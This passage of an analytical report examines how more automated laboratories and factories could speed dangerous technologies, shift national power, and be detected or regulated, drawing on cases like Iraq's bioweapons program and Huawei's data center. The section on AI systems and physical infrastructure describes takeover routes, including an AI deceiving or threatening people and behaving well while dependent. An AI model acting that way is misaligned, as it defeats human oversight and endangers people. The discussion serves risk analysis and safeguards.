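Solid parts have a different problem, because they tend to break at their worst flaw. Suppose a small metal sample has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a dangerous flaw. A part with 1,000 times the volume then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. An engineer who tested a few hundred small samples might never see the kind of flaw that would break the part.

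### Organs on chips

An organ-on-chip device holds living human cells in small channels and is designed to imitate the conditions inside an organ. According to *Accounts on Synthetic Cells* (2026), these devices can combine stem cells or small clumps of tissue with flowing liquid and apply pressure, heat or stretching. They are mainly meant to give more realistic tests than cells in a dish, and possibly to replace some animal tests. They are much slower than droplets because the cells need days or weeks to form working tissue.

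The best-known evidence on how well organ chips predict human responses comes from Emulate, a company that sells them. In 2022, its researchers reported testing 27 drugs on 870 liver chips. The chips detected 87 percent of the drugs that damage people's livers and did not flag any of the safe ones. The result is promising, especially because some of the harmful drugs had looked safe in animals, but it covers one organ and few drugs. By Scannell and Bosley's calculation, it takes about 250 drugs to tell a fairly good proxy from a slightly worse one. A liver chip would also miss harm to the heart, or toxicity that appears only after another organ has processed the drug.

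If liver chips prove reliable and regulators accept them, they could ease the shortage of research monkeys, though they would need a steady supply of human cells.

### Which fields could gain a thousandfold

The gains in this table are estimates based on the experiments above and on how physical effects change with size. Each gain is the increase in the number of tests compared with doing them one at a time at ordinary scale.

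| Field | Possible gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enzymes and antibodies | 1,000-fold or more | Each gene labels its own protein |
| Genes in cultured cells | 1,000-fold or more | Thousands of changes can share a flask |
| Liquid recipes and protein crystals | 10- to 1,000-fold | Small volumes work, but each recipe needs a label |
| Battery ceramics | Perhaps 10- to 100-fold in early screening | Thin films can stand in for some pellets |
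| Structural alloys | Small after early screening | Strength depends on flaws in full-sized parts |
| Engines | Almost none | Flames and airflow change with size |
| Animal studies | Large for effects on single cells, none for whole-body effects | One body gives one result for lifespan or toxicity |

Droplets are useful for growing protein crystals because finding the right conditions takes many attempts, and biologists often have only a little of the protein. They need the crystals to work out the protein's shape with X-rays. *Biomolecular crystallization in microfluidic devices* (2025) explains that researchers can change the mixture from droplet to droplet just by adjusting the flow of each liquid.

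Engine experiments are among the hardest to shrink. A gasoline flame goes out in a gap narrower than about two millimeters because the walls absorb its heat, so nobody can test combustion in a microscopic engine. Engineers can test small samples of the metals and fuels, but eventually they have to run the whole engine for thousands of hours.

Even where it is possible to test a thousand times as many candidates, progress would increase by much less. In the simplified version of Scannell and Bosley's model, testing 10 million candidates instead of 10,000, with a proxy that has a 0.4 correlation with the real outcome, improves the chosen candidate by only about a third. A better proxy could improve it more. Droplets are most valuable when good candidates are so rare that a smaller search would probably find none, as with horseradish peroxidase.

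*Autonomous Droplet Microfluidic Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that getting a microfluidic device to work well can take months or years of repeated testing, which is one reason most laboratories still use plates. AI could shorten that work by predicting how droplets will form. Once a design works, copies are cheap and fit on a bench, so a company could expand its screening without constructing a building that outsiders would notice.

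## What more laboratories would mean for hazardous physical technologies

The laboratories that test battery materials and drugs could also help develop weapons. How much sooner a weapon would be developed with more laboratories depends on what limits its development now, and some weapons aren't limited by a shortage of laboratories.

In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse name four physical technologies that could become much more dangerous during a burst of rapid progress: engineered pathogens, swarms of small armed drones, much larger nuclear arsenals, and atomically precise manufacturing. The table gives rough judgments of what each would need. Biology has two rows because misusing existing knowledge takes less research than creating something new.

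| Technology | New experimental knowledge | Serial time | Size of plant | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger nuclear arsenals | Little, for states that already have them | Years, mostly construction | Very large | Factories and policy |
| Drone swarms | Moderate | Short tests, then factory building | Large | Factories |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Enormous | Unknown, probably many dependent rounds | Unknown | Experiments |
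| New pathogens | Varies, possibly a great deal | Varies, possibly long | Small | Experiments and skill |
| Misuse of existing biological knowledge | Little | Short | Small | Skill and access |

### Arsenals, drones and unproven machines

A state with nuclear weapons already knows how to make more, so extra laboratories would add little to its arsenal, but extra industry could add a lot. The destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a vastly larger industrial base could support far larger arsenals. They consider a catastrophic nuclear winter unlikely with today's arsenals, though some climate scientists disagree, and much more likely with arsenals many times bigger. However, production capacity hasn't limited arsenals for decades. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, although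 its economy is far larger. More factories would matter most if governments started another arms race.

Small drones already exist too, so a swarm depends more on mass production than on discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Making that many would be much harder than storing them. Manufacturers made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, and if output doubled every year, they would need about nine years to make eight billion. Faster industrial growth would hasten this danger more than extra laboratories would.

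No one has yet built a working machine for atomically precise manufacturing, so progress depends on experiments. A shortage of laboratories probably delays this technology, along with the medicines and other useful things such a machine might make.

### Why scarce capital protects least in biology

A pathogen that spreads from person to person multiplies without a factory. A shortage of robots, steel or laboratory space would therefore hold back a biological attack less than it would hold back the other dangers. Lack of skill and lack of access to materials are bigger obstacles. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed.

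Developing new agents would also take experiments, because someone still has to make and test whatever an AI system designs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) both point out. But design is getting easier. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) writes that scientists recently showed AI can help produce novel viruses, and wants governments to build layers of defense before the capability matures.

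Automated laboratories could also lower the skill barrier to developing weapons. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote users, can cut some research from months to hours. It warns that the specialized skills that once limited who could develop weapons may become more widespread, though it calls the evidence on AI and biological weapons limited and contested.

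The best current systems still rely heavily on experts. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People built it, prepared its reagents and dealt with some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous there.

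Building more laboratories might raise biological risk mainly by adding places where someone could order an experiment. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that a person can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots run it in another. Suppose each remote laboratory has a 0.1 percent chance per year of unknowingly carrying out a dangerous order. The chance that at least one does so in a year is 2 percent with 20 laboratories and 86 percent with 2,000, unless screening improves as the number grows.

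### How the Manhattan Project bought time

For technologies that do need large plants, the question is how much time extra spending can save. The most famous case is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its leaders knew of several ways to produce the material for a bomb, but not which would work on a large scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material they needed, and was horrified when they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011).

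Groves responded by building several production routes at once. President Roosevelt had given tentative approval in January 1942. By November, a month before physicists achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, the leaders had decided to skip the pilot stage and go straight from research to full-scale production. They did build a pilot plant for plutonium in Tennessee, but started on the enormous production works at Hanford, Washington, only six months later, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, three and a half years after the tentative approval.

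Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the spending to the end of 1945.

| Item | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| K-25 uranium plant | $512 million | 27% |
| Y-12 uranium plant | $478 million | 25% |
| S-50 uranium plant | $16 million | 1% |
| Hanford plutonium works | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos laboratory | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
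| Everything else | $350 million | 19% |

The Manhattan Project spent about three quarters of its money on its four production sites and less than 8 percent on research. Haste added to the cost. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how engineers settled the plant designs before research on three unproven processes was finished, which led to repeated shutdowns. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) reports that the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times the first estimate, though that estimate covered only the period to 1944.

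Suppose four production routes each take two years to build and each have an even chance of working. Trying them one at a time until one works takes almost four years on average, and could take eight. Building all four at once takes two years but costs about twice as much on average. Either way, the chance that at least one works is 94 percent. A fifth route would raise it only to 97 percent. Early research at RAND, an American research organization, similarly concluded that the benefit of extra routes drops quickly after three or four.

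The real project went less smoothly because some steps could not overlap. Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium in April 1944, and by July its scientists had concluded that their preferred bomb design would not work with it. Uranium production was also far behind schedule. Lenfle points out that the project therefore had plutonium but no workable design for it, and a design for a uranium bomb but no uranium to put in it. The project recovered partly because Los Alamos had kept a small team working on a backup design. Its leaders also realized that one uranium plant's output could feed another, so the plants did not have to compete, and they added S-50, which used a process they had earlier rejected. Having several routes under way gave them alternatives when their plans failed.

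The Manhattan Project shows that a government can save years by paying for plants it may not need, but it is weak evidence that the same approach would work for other technologies. People remember the project because it succeeded, and physicists had published the main facts about nuclear fission before it began. It also had one concrete goal, and the government was its only customer. Stine contrasts it with American energy research, which had several conflicting goals and cost more than five times as much over 35 years, after adjusting for inflation. Most people consider that effort less successful.

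A closer comparison is the nuclear-powered airplane that the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project, tried to develop. Work ran from 1946 to 1961 and cost about $1 billion, according to GAO, the government's auditor. GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963) found that no airplane had flown on nuclear power and nobody had built a prototype.

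Money would be less of an obstacle now. The Manhattan Project cost about $30 to $50 billion in today's money, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The five technology firms are forecast to make $755 billion in capital investments in 2026, an average of about $63 billion a month.

### Whether a lead could become decisive

A country that expanded its laboratories and factories faster than its rivals might gain a lasting military advantage. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon, and would need few people to make or use them. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

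That advantage would be smaller at the start. If output takes four years to double, as electricity does at first in Binder's transition model, a two-year lead means producing only about 1.4 times as much as rivals. They would have some time to react before the gap became large.

With a constant doubling time, the ratio between two economies also stops growing once both have automated. For one to leave the other far behind, growth has to speed up as an economy gets larger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, models this with the formula

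Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The formula eventually gives infinite output, which no real economy could reach. The table shows what happens on the way there if the leader starts with 60 percent of world output and the others trade freely among themselves.

| Time elapsed before the leader's output becomes infinite | Leader | Everyone else | Leader's share |
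|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50% | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter now. Davidson thinks that it could reach about 70 percent if AI did for it what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

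If slow experiments held technology back, a leader could still grow very fast by copying today's factories, as in Binder's main calculation, but its share wouldn't keep rising. The same point weakens a claim in the notes to Forethought's podcast that twice a rival's output could mean 30 years of technological advantage. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output, but much of that growth came from better technology. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories would have more weapons, but they wouldn't be 30 years more advanced.

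Davidson's own main doubt is that rivals would copy the leader's technology. He expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories, for example, because most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States. The same would probably apply to laboratories, so the leader would have to give up a lot of business to keep the new capacity at home. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replied that spying and copying happen at a human pace, so they wouldn't speed up a hundredfold just because the leader's research did. That seems right if people do the copying, but less convincing if the follower has AI systems that can take apart a robot and work out how to make it.

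Copying an AI model may not be enough, however. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma models a leader and a follower competing in AI capability, economic use and computing infrastructure. He argues that the follower can catch up in capability while remaining behind in infrastructure. A country with equally good AI but a tenth of the laboratories would still get fewer results.

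Davidson also considers a single company with $1 trillion of factories and machines and a nine-month lead in AI. To overtake the world's $400 trillion of physical capital in that time, the company would have to double its own capital about once a month. Davidson thought this unlikely because he expected doubling to take about a year at first, and at that pace overtaking the world would take about nine years. He later said it would be more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously.

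Even a large economic lead might not give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. The Soviet Union deterred the United States for decades with a much smaller economy. If a rival launched 1,000 warheads and a missile defense stopped 99 percent of them, ten would get through. A government would want to know its defense worked far better than that, but it couldn't test it against a real attack of that size. Armed forces also need time to learn to use new weapons, and more laboratories would do little to shorten that time.

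Building more laboratories could increase the risk of war even if it never produced a decisive weapon, because of how rivals might react. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state expecting its rival to develop an effective missile defense might attack first, while its own weapons could still get through.

### AI systems and physical infrastructure

An AI system acting against human interests would depend on the people it was working against for electricity, chips and repairs. Robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories would remove that dependence. Davidson and Hadshar write in a note for Forethought that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover possible sooner. Laboratories would be a small part of that infrastructure, but they could help an AI system improve the robots and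 test its own designs.

A lack of robots wouldn't rule out a takeover. Dictators control countries without doing the physical work themselves, and an AI system might likewise get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. It might also gain control of existing machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could seize an automated military through hidden instructions or a cyberattack, and an AI system might do the same.

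Depending on people gives such a system a reason to wait and to help with the buildout. Its good behavior while it still needed people would then be poor evidence of how it would behave later. But a plan to take over would also involve slow steps and uncertain results, with no chance to rehearse it in full. In the meantime, people could keep important factories and power stations under separate control, so that one faulty system couldn't run them all.

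### When extra capacity favors protection

Protection also needs laboratories to develop vaccines and detectors, and factories to make them in large numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend stockpiling advanced protective equipment and installing far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in indoor air.

Extra factories probably help defenders against pathogens more than they help attackers. An attacker may need only a small laboratory and so gain little from them, while defenders have eight billion people to protect. If factories could make a billion good reusable masks a year, making one for everyone would take eight years. Ten times the capacity would cut that to about ten months.

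Drones are harder to defend against. Suppose an attacking drone costs $500 and stopping it costs $2,000. The defender must spend four times as much as the attacker, and that ratio stays the same if both sides' factories become ten times as productive. If the attacker launches ten times as many drones and the same share gets through, ten times as many get through. MacAskill and Moorhouse say building a swarm is currently much cheaper than protecting against one. More production would favor the defender only if the cost of stopping a drone fell faster than the cost of making one.

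The effect of extra laboratories is less clear than that of extra factories. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also help create a weapon (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Attackers can choose when to act, and they need only one success. If defenders wait for a new pathogen before designing a vaccine, more laboratories cannot remove delays such as the weeks between doses and the months of follow-up in the COVID-19 trials.

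Laboratories help defenders most when their work is useful against many threats and can start before an attack. Researchers can test masks and far-UVC lamps years in advance, without knowing which pathogen is coming. They could also develop vaccines against whole families of viruses, though they would need to publish less about anything that could make a virus more dangerous.

Someone would have to pay for all this in advance. A stockpile of masks earns its owner nothing until people need them, so governments would probably have to order it while the factories that make them could be making more profitable things.

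## Whether a large buildout would be visible and could be governed

If governments could see a buildout coming, they would have time to stockpile protective equipment, write rules or negotiate before the new laboratories opened. They could expect a warning mainly because physical capital is hard to hide. Builders need land, permits and power connections, then equipment and staff, and people outside the project learn about each of these.

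### Signs before a laboratory opens

The two schedules given earlier for a new battery laboratory in the United States give a rough idea of how much warning there would be. The laboratory opens after 34 months at the ordinary pace or 20 months when sped up.

| Sign | Who could notice | Months before opening, ordinary pace | Months before opening, sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit application | Local officials and neighbors | 28 | 18 |
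| Equipment orders | Instrument makers | 28 | 18 |
| Groundbreaking | Satellites | 22 | 17 |
| Equipment shipments | Customs offices, if goods cross a border | 16 | 6 |
| Hiring of installation crews | Anyone reading job advertisements | 10 | 6 |

Satellites can show cleared land, new buildings, cooling equipment and parked cars, but not what happens indoors. Trade records show what crossed a border and the declared buyer. Suppliers probably know the most, because a few companies make most of the advanced instruments, and suppliers install and repair the machines they sell. But they usually keep their order books private.

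A company that moves into an existing building reveals much less. Satellite images might show nothing until new equipment appeared on the roof, but suppliers would still know from the first order. Anything that makes a buildout faster also shortens the warning. Someone who noticed the start of work on xAI's data center in Memphis would have had only four months' warning.

### Huawei's data center in Horinger

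Data centers show how much outsiders can learn about a large site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, mostly from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, then used the amount of heat those units could remove to work out how much power the computers could use. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were probably inside.

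They concluded that the campus had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is wide, but the estimate is good enough to answer their main question, because the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times the capacity of their central estimate.

Blurred colors over the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and water vapor above a tower suggested that a building was in use. One part of the campus had nearly identical three-story buildings with far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye left it out of their count.

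Land clearing also gave early warning of the site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of clearing to October 2023, 20 months before the first AI building opened in June 2025. Another building was under construction in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028.

Laboratories would be harder to assess this way. A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is a good guide to how much computing it can do. A laboratory's ventilation depends on what its staff handle, and a building full of furnaces uses far more power than one full of microscopes. Huawei also wasn't hiding the campus, which began with an official ceremony.

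Counting a whole country's facilities is also much harder than studying one. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ 15-fold. Its own estimate comes from tracking more than 1,000 sites.

### Growth media in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq said it had never had more than a small research program with ten staff. The inspectors doubted this partly because of Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrient mixtures that laboratories use to grow bacteria.

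According to an April report from the United Nations (1995), Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospitals that used less than 200 kilograms a year. The purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left about 17 tonnes missing. Hospital use of 200 kilograms a year from 1988 to 1994 would explain only 1.4 tonnes of the missing amount.

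Hospitals also need packs of a kilogram or less because the mixture spoils after opening, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq said that rioters had destroyed the missing material along with the records. It produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

Inspectors were also suspicious of the Al Hakam plant. Iraq said it made animal feed there, but the plant's animal house had expensive air filters of a kind used in work with infectious material. Iraq had also given a false destination on the import papers for one of the plant's fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. A review in autumn 1994 compared Iraq's purchases of equipment and growth media with known uses and made the inspectors more suspicious of Al Hakam, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

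Iraq admitted on July 1, 1995, that it had produced biological agents for weapons. In August, the general who had overseen its weapons programs fled to Jordan. Within days, Iraq also admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995).

The case is good evidence that purchases can expose a hidden program, but the warning came very late. The growth media had arrived seven years before Iraq's admission, and the import figures were of little use until inspectors could search warehouses and find out how much hospitals used. Trade records also help only while a country has to import what it needs. Smithson reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that Iraq learned to make its own growth media after having trouble buying it in 1990. An automated industry that made its own instruments and reagents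 would leave few trade records, although its factories and power stations would be easy to see.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union hid a much larger program for longer. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971. A few months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Smithson estimates that the program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Nearly half of the staff worked for Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization, and many of its plants also made ordinary medicines and veterinary products.

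Western governments noticed parts of the program but misjudged what they saw.

| Date | What outsiders saw | What they missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Images of an apparent military site on an island in the Aral Sea | A 1965 American report did not classify it as a biological test site, partly because its test grids were small and its airstrip basic |
| 1979–1980 | Reports of anthrax deaths in the city of Sverdlovsk | Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which left the cause in dispute |
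| 1980s | At least seven military facilities and heavy spending on biotechnology | Most of the civilian network |
| October 1989 | A Soviet institute director defected to Britain and described the program | Many details, which a second senior defector supplied in 1992 |

The Sverdlovsk deaths came from an accident at a military laboratory. Satellites had photographed the area at the time, but the National Security Archive says American analysts looked more closely at the images only after newspapers reported an outbreak. They then found roadblocks and what seemed to be decontamination trucks. AI could search old images much faster than the analysts did, but it would still need specific signs to look for. One building at a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan held ten four-story fermenters, and little on the outside suggested they were there.

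Most of what outsiders know about the Soviet biological weapons program came from people who had worked in it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the official documents of the time are still secret. Iraq's fullest admissions also followed a defection. A laboratory run by robots would have far fewer people who could defect or talk to a journalist, so automation could remove one of the best sources of warning. Its computers would keep detailed records, but outsiders would need permission or espionage to read them.

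Discovering the program didn't end it either. Leitenberg writes that American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it, without success. Talks about access to Russia's military laboratories broke down in 1996, and the three main ones were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

### Why size doesn't reveal purpose

One of those sites, Sergiev Posad-6, has been expanding since 2022. The Lowy Institute describes satellite images of ten new buildings there, totaling more than 250,000 square feet, about four times the size of Carnegie Mellon's robotic laboratory. The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* reports that the buildings have large air-handling units on their roofs, which suggest laboratories for very dangerous microbes. Russia says it studies such microbes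 to defend against bioterrorism. A weapons laboratory and a defensive one could need the same ventilation, so the images can't show whether the site is for weapons or defense.

A worldwide buildout would make this problem worse. Suppose there are 1,000 large laboratories, two of which are secretly developing weapons, and that satellite images show suspicious features at 90 percent of weapons laboratories and 5 percent of ordinary ones. Analysts would flag about 52 laboratories, and about one in 29 of those would be a weapons laboratory. If the number of ordinary laboratories grew tenfold and there were still two weapons laboratories, analysts would flag about 500, and only about one in 280 would be a weapons laboratory.

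Small laboratories, such as those that use droplet devices, might show no suspicious features. A company could also put 100 robots in 20 rented buildings instead of a single new building. Suppliers would still receive orders for 100 robots, but they would recognize the buildout only if they knew the 20 buyers were connected. The technologies that most need large plants, such as nuclear weapons and drone swarms, are therefore easier to monitor than biology.

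### What existing rules can reach

Governments already have several ways to control dangerous research and equipment, though they designed none of them for a boom in automated laboratories.

| Rule | What it can reach | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical plants above set sizes | Most small research laboratories | In force since 1997, with inspectors |
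| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons, on paper | Violations that members hide | In force since 1975, still without inspectors in 2026 |
| Laboratory licensing | Laboratories that hold listed pathogens | Work on unlisted organisms | Varies by country; an American order in May 2025 called for tighter rules |
| Export controls | Equipment crossing borders | Equipment made or already in the country | About 40 governments coordinate their lists |
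| Screening of DNA orders | Customers of companies that screen | Laboratories that make their own DNA | An American order in May 2025 called for a revised framework |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model for governing large laboratories. Its members declare relevant plants every year, and inspectors visit to check the declarations. The output at which a plant must be declared depends on what it makes. For many ordinary organic chemicals, the threshold is 200 tonnes a year, even if the plant makes nothing dangerous. A member can also demand an inspection of an undeclared site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

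The Biological Weapons Convention could have had similar powers. Britain's original draft provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped them from the final text. Negotiations on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, and in 2022 the members set up a working group to reconsider the question. Many governments think inspectors could never verify a ban on biological weapons, because vaccine plants and breweries use much of the same equipment, but Smithson argues that the inspections in Iraq showed verification is possible.

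The Iraqi inspections partly support her. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* summarizes the account of a former inspector, who says nobody has found evidence of banned biological work there during the monitoring from 1995 to 1998 and who considered unannounced visits the most powerful tool. But the inspectors watched 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, and made more than 150 visits in about six months. At that rate, 10,000 laboratories would need about 38,000 visits a year. Iraq had also just lost a war and was under sanctions, while most governments could refuse such close supervision.

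In the United States, licensing depends mainly on which pathogens a laboratory holds. Laboratories have to register with the government if they hold a listed pathogen, so one that tests harmless yeast is exempt however many robots it has. A list also works poorly for organisms that nobody has made yet. Some offenders would ignore safety rules. Iraq produced its biological agents in buildings without the physical barriers that a licensed laboratory would need, so a search for high-containment laboratories could have missed them.

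*Export controls* can delay a buyer, especially when only one or two companies make an instrument. But in the late 1980s, when a supplier's government refused to license the sale of a 5,000-liter fermenter to Iraq, Iraq could still equip Al Hakam with nine smaller fermenters from its veterinary laboratories. Together, the nine fermenters held about 14,000 liters. A country with thousands of automated laboratories would have much more civilian equipment to divert.

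*Screening of DNA orders* can cover small laboratories that satellites can't detect. A company that makes DNA compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Screening is less effective if some companies don't do it, or if a laboratory has its own DNA-making machine. A 2024 American framework was meant to require federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace it.

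### Reporting or licensing large laboratories

Governments could fill some of these gaps by requiring large automated laboratories to report their existence. The nonprofit NTI, which works on nuclear and biological threats, makes a broader case for transparency in *Risky Business*, citing the construction at Sergiev Posad-6. A reporting rule would need a threshold that officials could measure, and each obvious choice has a weakness. The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

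| Threshold | Would include | Would miss | How officials could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 square feet | Carnegie Mellon's robotic laboratory | Work spread over many small sites | Satellite images and building records |
| 50 robots | Ginkgo's planned 97-robot laboratory | A few very fast machines | Suppliers' sales records |
| 100,000 tests a day | Recursion at full capacity | The A-Lab, at 21 recipes a day | Laboratory records |
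| 1,000 liters of fermenters | Vaccine plants, and many breweries | Research on small samples | Sales records and visits |

The number of tests is probably the worst choice of reporting threshold, because even a droplet sorter looking for a better detergent enzyme could run more than 100,000 in under a minute. Counting robots would be easier, as long as companies had to add up all the robots they control at every site. The total would then include robots spread across 20 rented buildings, provided the company was honest about controlling them. Governments could instead require reports from any company whose AI system directs experiments at more than a certain number of laboratories, wherever they are.

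None of these thresholds measures danger, so a sensible rule might require a short report from every large laboratory and a license only for risky work. A battery laboratory would only have to report its size, while one that grew dangerous viruses would need inspections and approval.

Reporting would help because officials can check whether a laboratory has declared itself more easily than they can judge its purpose. In the example with 10,000 laboratories, suppose 99 percent of the ordinary ones report and the two illegal ones don't. Analysts who looked for suspicious features only at unreported sites would flag about seven, and roughly one in four of those would be illegal. But an illegal laboratory could report itself as civilian, as Biopreparat's plants might have done, so inspectors would still have to make surprise visits to some reported laboratories.

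The burden on ordinary research would depend mostly on when approval is needed. In the faster schedule for the battery laboratory, the building is ready six months before its equipment arrives. A license that held up construction for six months would therefore not delay the opening, but it could if equipment makers delivered sooner.

Requiring approval for each experiment would slow research far more. If each of the six rounds in GPT-5's six-month project with Ginkgo had needed a 30-day review, the project would have taken about a year. Regulators could avoid most of that delay by approving a range of organisms and methods in advance, much as Intel's permit in Oregon let it change equipment without seeking approval each time. Laboratories would then need a new review only for work outside that range.

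Companies would also worry about revealing their plans to competitors. A report that gave only a laboratory's location, owner, size and general type of work would reduce that risk, and regulators could keep more sensitive details confidential. Small universities might struggle with the paperwork, which is a reason to set the threshold well above the size of a typical academic laboratory. But a high threshold would leave out the small biological laboratories that are hardest to detect, so DNA screening and pathogen licensing would still have to cover those.
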